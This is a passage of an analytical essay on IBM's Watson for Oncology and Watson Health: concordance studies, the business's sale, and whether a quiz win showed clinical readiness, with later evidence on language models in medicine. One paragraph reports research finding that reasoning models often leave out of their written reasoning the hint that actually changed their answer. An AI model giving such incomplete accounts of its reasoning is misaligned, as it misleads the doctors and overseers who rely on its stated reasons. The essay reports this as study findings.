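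But the defence does not cover how IBM described the product. In the spring of 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". IBM told Fortune that STAT's account was "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018). It told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the past year, which added national treatment guidelines for several cancers, and that 230 hospitals used the system.

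### Agreement with doctors

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of a group of doctors. For example, a study of 638 breast cancer patients in India compared Watson's advice with that of a hospital's tumour board, a panel of 12 to 15 specialists. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports that, in results presented in 2016, the two agreed in 90% of cases. But agreement was nearly 80% for patients whose cancer had not spread and 45% for those whose cancer had.

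These numbers cannot all measure the same thing, because every patient belongs to one of the two groups and an overall rate cannot be higher than both group rates. The 90% probably counts matches with either a green or an orange treatment, while the lower figures count only green. A later figure of 93% from India counted both green and orange, according to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*. This looser definition makes agreement easier, since a system that lists several acceptable treatments has several chances to match the board.

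Results elsewhere varied widely. Oncologists at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) reviewed 26 studies of the system and found agreement rates from 23.2% to 95.83%.

The rate at which Watson agreed with a tumour board does not show whether patients benefit. If Watson agreed every time, every patient would get the treatment they would have got without it. Watson could improve the board's decisions only by disagreeing and being right, and a concordance study counts every such case against the system. Agreement can also be low for reasons unrelated to the quality of Watson's recommendations. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

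A system that only matches good doctors could still save them time, or help in places that have none. The most promising case was a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This was reported to STAT by Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at a Thai hospital whose parent company owned most of the Mongolian one. He gave no figures on how patients fared. The patients plausibly did better than they would have with generalists alone, and a trial could have shown whether they did.

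IBM never ran a randomised trial of the product before selling it. Norden told STAT in 2017 that nobody had run one of parachutes either, because their value was obvious. But in his internal presentation that June, he had warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best", and that IBM's concordance studies used a design that made "negative findings unlikely".

### A partial success in genomics

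IBM's work with the University of North Carolina went better, though it started badly. The oncologists had seen the Jeopardy! match and expected a machine that would give them answers, while IBM's engineers struggled with gaps and errors in the genetic data. "We talked past each other for about a year," Norman Sharpless, who headed the university's cancer centre, told Lohr.

They eventually found a job that suited the technology. Watson read thousands of research papers for mentions of gene mutations and matched them to those in a patient's tumour. Sometimes this turned up a treatment doctors might have missed. The resulting product, Watson for Genomics, had helped oncologists with the care of more than 2,700 American veterans by July 2018, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA and IBM Watson Health Extend Partnership to Support Veterans With Cancer* (2018). It is unknown how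 many of them did better as a result. IBM discontinued the product at the end of 2020, along with Watson for Oncology.

### The business

Watson Health was always much larger than its cancer products. IBM set it up in 2015 and quickly spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and scans. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall* lists these companies as Phytel, Explorys, Merge Healthcare and Truven Health Analytics. Truven alone cost $2.6 billion. By 2017 the division employed 7,000 people.

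By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer work with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. In early 2021, when news broke that IBM was considering selling Watson Health, the business had nearly $1 billion in annual revenue but was still unprofitable. Most of that revenue probably came from the companies IBM had bought, because a few hundred hospitals paying at most $1,000 per patient could hardly account for it.

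In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, but AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* cites a Bloomberg report that put it at more than $1 billion. IBM kept the Watson name. In a statement carried by GovCon Wire, Tom Rosamilia, the head of IBM's software business, said the sale would let the company concentrate on cloud computing and AI.

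The sale closed at the end of June, and the business became Merative. Fierce Healthcare's *Watson Health, under new investment firm ownership, is reborn as Merative* lists its six initial product lines, which include MarketScan (a database of insurance claims), Micromedex (a drug reference) and software for medical images, but no cancer adviser. The following January, Axios (2023) called Merative a "hodgepodge of health tech assets". Gerry McCarthy, its chief executive, said it was concentrating on organic growth but was open to buying other companies. Unnamed sources said its strategy could include spinoffs as well as acquisitions.

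## Why a quiz victory did not carry over to the clinic

When Ford asked about IBM's mixed results with Watson, he also asked whether they had anything to do with Ferrucci's concern about machines that cannot explain themselves. Ferrucci did not take up that part of the question. But elsewhere in the interview, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast a year later, he said a good deal about when people should act on a machine's answer. His remarks add up to an argument about quizzes and hospitals. Ferrucci never stated it in this form, and the four steps are the present author's reconstruction:

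1. The quiz rewarded a machine for picking a short right answer often enough.
2. A treatment decision needs reasons that hold for the individual patient and that a responsible person can examine.
3. Statistical matching of text does not supply such reasons.
4. So a high quiz score is weak evidence that a system is ready for the clinic.

Neither the collapse of Watson Health nor a success could settle whether the argument is right, because a system with only a quiz win behind it might still work well in a hospital.

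### How often is often enough

In the quiz, a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so the break-even point was a 50% chance of being right. The stakes in medicine are not equal. Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a right answer, *h* the harm of acting on a wrong one, and *p* the chance that the answer is right. Acting is better than doing nothing when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or *p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*). This threshold is 50% when the harm and benefit are equal, and 90% when the wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as the right one does good.

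Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical* (2011) made the same point three months after the broadcast. Confidence of 80% was enough for Watson to risk money on a quiz answer, but in a diagnosis it leaves a one-in-five chance that the patient has something else. The medical version would therefore list the less likely answers too.

A machine that is right often enough can be useful in medicine, provided its users set the required confidence according to the stakes and its confidence scores are still accurate for patients. In 2011 Ferrucci thought the quiz was quite close to this medical use. He told MDNews that a clue is a "case", a set of facts about something unknown, and that the unknown could just as well be a disease or a treatment. He added that for professionals "just delivering an answer is not sufficient", and that they also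 needed the evidence behind each confidence score.

A hospital also needed the quiz machine's ability to hold back when its confidence was low. Ari Caroline, who worked on the Memorial Sloan Kettering project, told Aventine that the system he saw there lacked this ability. It made recommendations even when it had too little information, and it was "often, frequently wrong". When it made mistakes, IBM's staff often corrected individual rules but left the underlying system unchanged. Caroline is not a neutral source, since his boss took him off the project after he fell out with IBM's team. If he is right, part of the problem was that the cancer product had lost the quiz machine's ability to hold back.

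### The 98% judgement

Ferrucci's main example of the need for individual reasons is his father's cardiac arrest, which he described on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The ambulance took a long time to arrive, and doctors then told Ferrucci that his father was brain-dead. By his account, they relied purely on statistics, telling him that a patient with these four features had a 98% chance of being brain-dead. He asked for direct evidence that his father's brain had stopped working, and they replied that the statistics were how they made the decision. Ferrucci refused to sign a do-not-resuscitate order. About 24 hours later, after many procedures, his father was sitting up in bed with no brain damage.

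Ferrucci concluded that the data behind the 98% did not adequately reflect the phenomenon. He said that doctors who know their model is weak should reason about the particular patient.

But one recovery cannot show that the figure was wrong. If 98% was right, the judgement would still be wrong for one such patient in 50, and Ferrucci's father may have been that patient. Ferrucci is also the only source for the story. Doctors normally diagnose brain death by examining reflexes and breathing at the bedside, so he may be remembering a prognosis as a diagnosis.

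Ferrucci made a better argument to the doctors at the time. He asked what would happen to his father if they did things his way, and the answer was that his father would die anyway, so waiting would do little harm. Suppose another day would settle the matter. Let *c* be the cost of that day, and *L* the loss from giving up on a patient who would have recovered. Waiting is better when 0.02*L* is greater than 0.98*c*, or when *L* is more than 49 times *c*. A life is surely worth more than 49 days of hospital care. This argument is also statistical, and it supports Ferrucci. On his telling, the doctors' mistake was to assume that a high probability settled what to do.

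Ferrucci's contrast between statistics and "deductive" evidence is too sharp. A doctor can learn from a brain scan largely because researchers have studied earlier patients with similar scans. The scan's advantage is that it adds information about this patient that the four features left out. Ferrucci partly accepted this. He said it would take studies to find out how often direct evidence does better, and that the right method also depends on how quickly the doctors must decide.

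### Whether a decision needs reasons

In the abstract of a 2017 MIT talk, *Machines As Thought Partners*, Ferrucci wrote that AI systems should propose answers and explain why they make sense. He does not insist on this everywhere. If driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers but could not explain what they were doing, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, "I don't know that I care." He thought explanations would matter when something went wrong and people had to decide who was liable. He also conceded that people who make medical and legal decisions often rely on hunches, biases and averages themselves. He told Ford about doctors who recommend a treatment because of what happens 90% of the time, and asked whether a patient should be satisfied with that.

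These concessions seriously weaken the claim that a treatment decision needs individual reasons. If trials showed that patients lived longer when their doctors followed a system that gave no explanations, refusing to use it would shorten lives. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, because trials show that they help.

But the driverless car in Ferrucci's example has a safety record, which Watson for Oncology never had. Without a record, a doctor has little basis for judging a recommendation except the reasons for it. In a similar example from business, Ferrucci described an employee who recommends launching a product because of a good feeling. The boss replies that the employee has been right before, but now the whole company is at stake.

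A good prediction can also be useless for choosing a treatment. Isaac Kohane, who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, gave Aventine a striking example. He described white men aged 50 to 65 with a low white blood cell count. If the blood test took place at three in the morning, their chance of dying within three years was 53%. If it took place at three in the afternoon, it was under 3%. The reason is that hospitals draw blood in the middle of the night from people who look as if they are dying. A program could use the hour to predict deaths very well, but nobody would save a patient by moving the test to the afternoon. To choose a treatment, a doctor has to know what causes what, and a good explanation would say. (A randomised trial also tests causes, which is why a good enough trial can stand in for an explanation.)

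### Whether matching text can supply reasons

Ferrucci's own research counts against the claim that matching text cannot supply reasons. Before building WatsonPaths, his team asked medical experts how they answered exam questions about patients. Many drew a diagram that led from the symptoms through likely causes to a conclusion. Lally and colleagues give the example of a woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin indicates anaemia. The kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone the body needs to make red blood cells, and a lack of it causes anaemia. Together, these pieces of evidence point to erythropoietin deficiency.

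WatsonPaths built diagrams of this kind by asking Watson many small factual questions and calculating which conclusion the answers best supported. Watson could attach the passages behind each answer, so a doctor could read the evidence for a link. The system did better than Watson alone on practice questions for medical exams. But the software that picked out the facts about the patient had a precision of 71% and a recall of 65%, so it missed about a third of them even in tidy exam questions. A doctor checking the chain of reasons could therefore find that it started from wrong or missing facts about the patient.

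Large language models, which learn by predicting text from enormous amounts of it, have done much more to undermine the claim. In 2018 Ferrucci told Ford that machines were "not even close" to communicating fluently about what they had read. He did not think it was impossible. A neural network might learn to map stories to their meanings, he said, but nobody had the data, because people do not write down enough of what they understand. Language models got around this by learning mostly from ordinary text, without labels for its meaning. They now converse fluently about almost any document a user gives them. As early as 2023, Nori and colleagues got the model GPT-4 to answer 90% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*

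Interviewing a patient is harder than sitting an exam. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective competence measures, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. In subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). Baichuan-M2 dates from 2025 and is far smaller than the leading general models, so the 27-point gap is weak evidence of how a trainee compares with the best AI of late 2026.

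Doctors often can't trust the reasons these models give as an account of how they reached their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Fluent reasoning can evidently leave out whatever decided the answer, though both models are now old and the questions were not about patients.

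Yet a doctor can check an argument without knowing how the model produced it. If a model recommends against bevacizumab because the patient is bleeding, the doctor can examine the patient and read the drug's warning. Language models do supply such reasons, so this part of Ferrucci's argument is out of date.

The remaining danger is that a bad reason can sound convincing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Ferrucci warned of a "super parrot" whose language would sound smart but might not survive critical questioning. He said people would read their own understanding into it, as they do with each other. His remedy is to keep language and logic separate, and he has a stake in it because his company, Elemental Cognition, takes that approach. He also said on Life Stories in 2024 that AI systems should trace knowledge back to its sources.

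### From test scores to patients

The conclusion that a test score is weak evidence of readiness holds up much better. Bean and colleagues (2025) tested it almost directly in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten written by doctors. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told a control group to use whatever they normally would at home.

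| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group on either task. Users left out important details, the models sometimes gave misleading advice, and people did not always follow correct suggestions. The models had the medical knowledge, so the main problem was communication. Ferrucci had listed dialogue and follow-up questions among the things the quiz did not test.

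The participants were members of the public acting out a case, so the result may not apply to doctors or to people who are really ill. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks better questions might reduce the gap considerably. But someone would have to test it with users to find out, because the score of 94.9% did not reveal the problem.

Watson for Oncology never had a randomized trial like the one researchers in Sweden ran on AI-supported breast screening. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, the software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the high-risk scans went to a second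 radiologist. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more tumours does not help if the extra ones would never have caused trouble. The researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which are often more dangerous. The AI group had 12% fewer of these. That difference could easily be chance, but the result is good evidence that reducing the workload with AI did not lead to more missed cancers.

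The software produced only a score and marks on an image, far less than the explanations Ferrucci wants. Radiologists could examine the marked area and decide for themselves, and the trial showed that this worked. That is strong evidence against demanding a full explanation from every medical system, although calling a woman back for another look is a less serious step than choosing her chemotherapy. The trial also supports his conclusion, because the argument for using the software is based on how it performed in actual screening.

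### Other explanations of the failures

Ferrucci's argument is about what anyone could infer from the quiz victory. It might also explain why IBM's cancer projects failed, but there are several more ordinary competing explanations.

One explanation is that IBM aimed too high. Shane Greenstein, who co-wrote a Harvard Business School case study of the MD Anderson project, told Lohr that the partners had chosen "the highest bar possible" with an immature technology. Martin Kohn's advice to begin with narrow demonstrations is consistent with this. The explanation accounts for why the work in North Carolina went better once the partners had narrowed the job, but it accounts less well for why Watson for Oncology, a much simpler product, still disappointed many hospitals.

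Kohn's recollection also calls for some caution, because slides that IBM (2012) produced for a Watson presentation, filed under his name, promote "deep diagnosis and treatment assistance for physicians". He may have presented the company's position in public while arguing for a narrower one in private, or he may have come to the narrower view later.

Manoj Saxena said the work proved much harder than IBM had anticipated. That explains the delays well, including MD Anderson's 12 contract extensions and the year that North Carolina's oncologists and IBM's engineers spent misunderstanding each other. But it is a kind account from someone who used to run the business, and it does not explain what IBM did after its own staff described the problems. Andrew Norden presented his slides on unsafe advice in the summer of 2017, yet in 2018, according to Aventine, Ginni Rometty was still telling Fox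 Business that Watson for Oncology gave patients in India a chance of world-class care.

Sales-led management explains that better. Current and former IBM insiders told Lohr that executives from services and sales had dominated the company's top management until recently. They said product specialists might have better understood that IBM's scientists had custom-built Watson for a quiz. Caroline's account fits this. His hospital had proposed a research collaboration, but his team dealt only with people from IBM's corporate side, who wanted data and doctors' time. A sales culture could also explain why IBM sold treatment advice without a randomised trial. But the software at MD Anderson also had trouble working out the order of a patient's past treatments, which more modest selling would not have fixed.

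Poor data explains that better. Kohane told Aventine that cleaning data and getting access to it is 80% of the work in machine learning, and that this part of the Watson project was not done well. Caroline gave an example from breast cancer. Doctors choosing a treatment want to know whether a tumour is HER2-positive, meaning it carries a particular marker. Hospitals had built their structured records around billing, so this fact appeared only in the doctors' notes. Bad records explain much of the trouble in Houston and North Carolina, but little about Watson for Oncology, because its training cases were largely invented and hospital staff entered each patient's details themselves.

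Weak project control is relevant mainly to MD Anderson, where it helps explain why the hospital got so little for its money and why nobody connected the pilots to the new record system.

Ferrucci's argument implies that a quiz win would have been weak evidence of readiness for the clinic even with good managers, clean records and careful contracts at IBM and its partners. The other two explanations, aiming too high and expecting quick progress, are closer to his, since executives who took the quiz win as strong evidence would naturally do both.

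His argument fits the Oncology Expert Advisor best, because that system had to interpret records and medical literature. It fits Watson for Oncology only in part. That product's advice came from its trainers, so the limits of text matching cannot explain why it recommended bevacizumab for a bleeding patient. His point about the need for reasons still applies, because users got a colour-coded recommendation and a list of studies that did not always support it.

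Ferrucci did not see any of this as a reason to stay out of medicine. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) described the steps needed to adapt DeepQA for clinical advice. After he began working with Bridgewater, Ferrucci told Pipe Dream, Binghamton University's student newspaper, that he had dreamed since high school of using computers to help doctors with diagnosis. After the quiz, he said, the "next really exciting thing" was to convince IBM to pursue medicine. He wanted Watson to read journals and books directly, because by the time people finish writing medical knowledge into rules by hand, "the knowledge is old", but Watson for Oncology ended up depending on manual updates.
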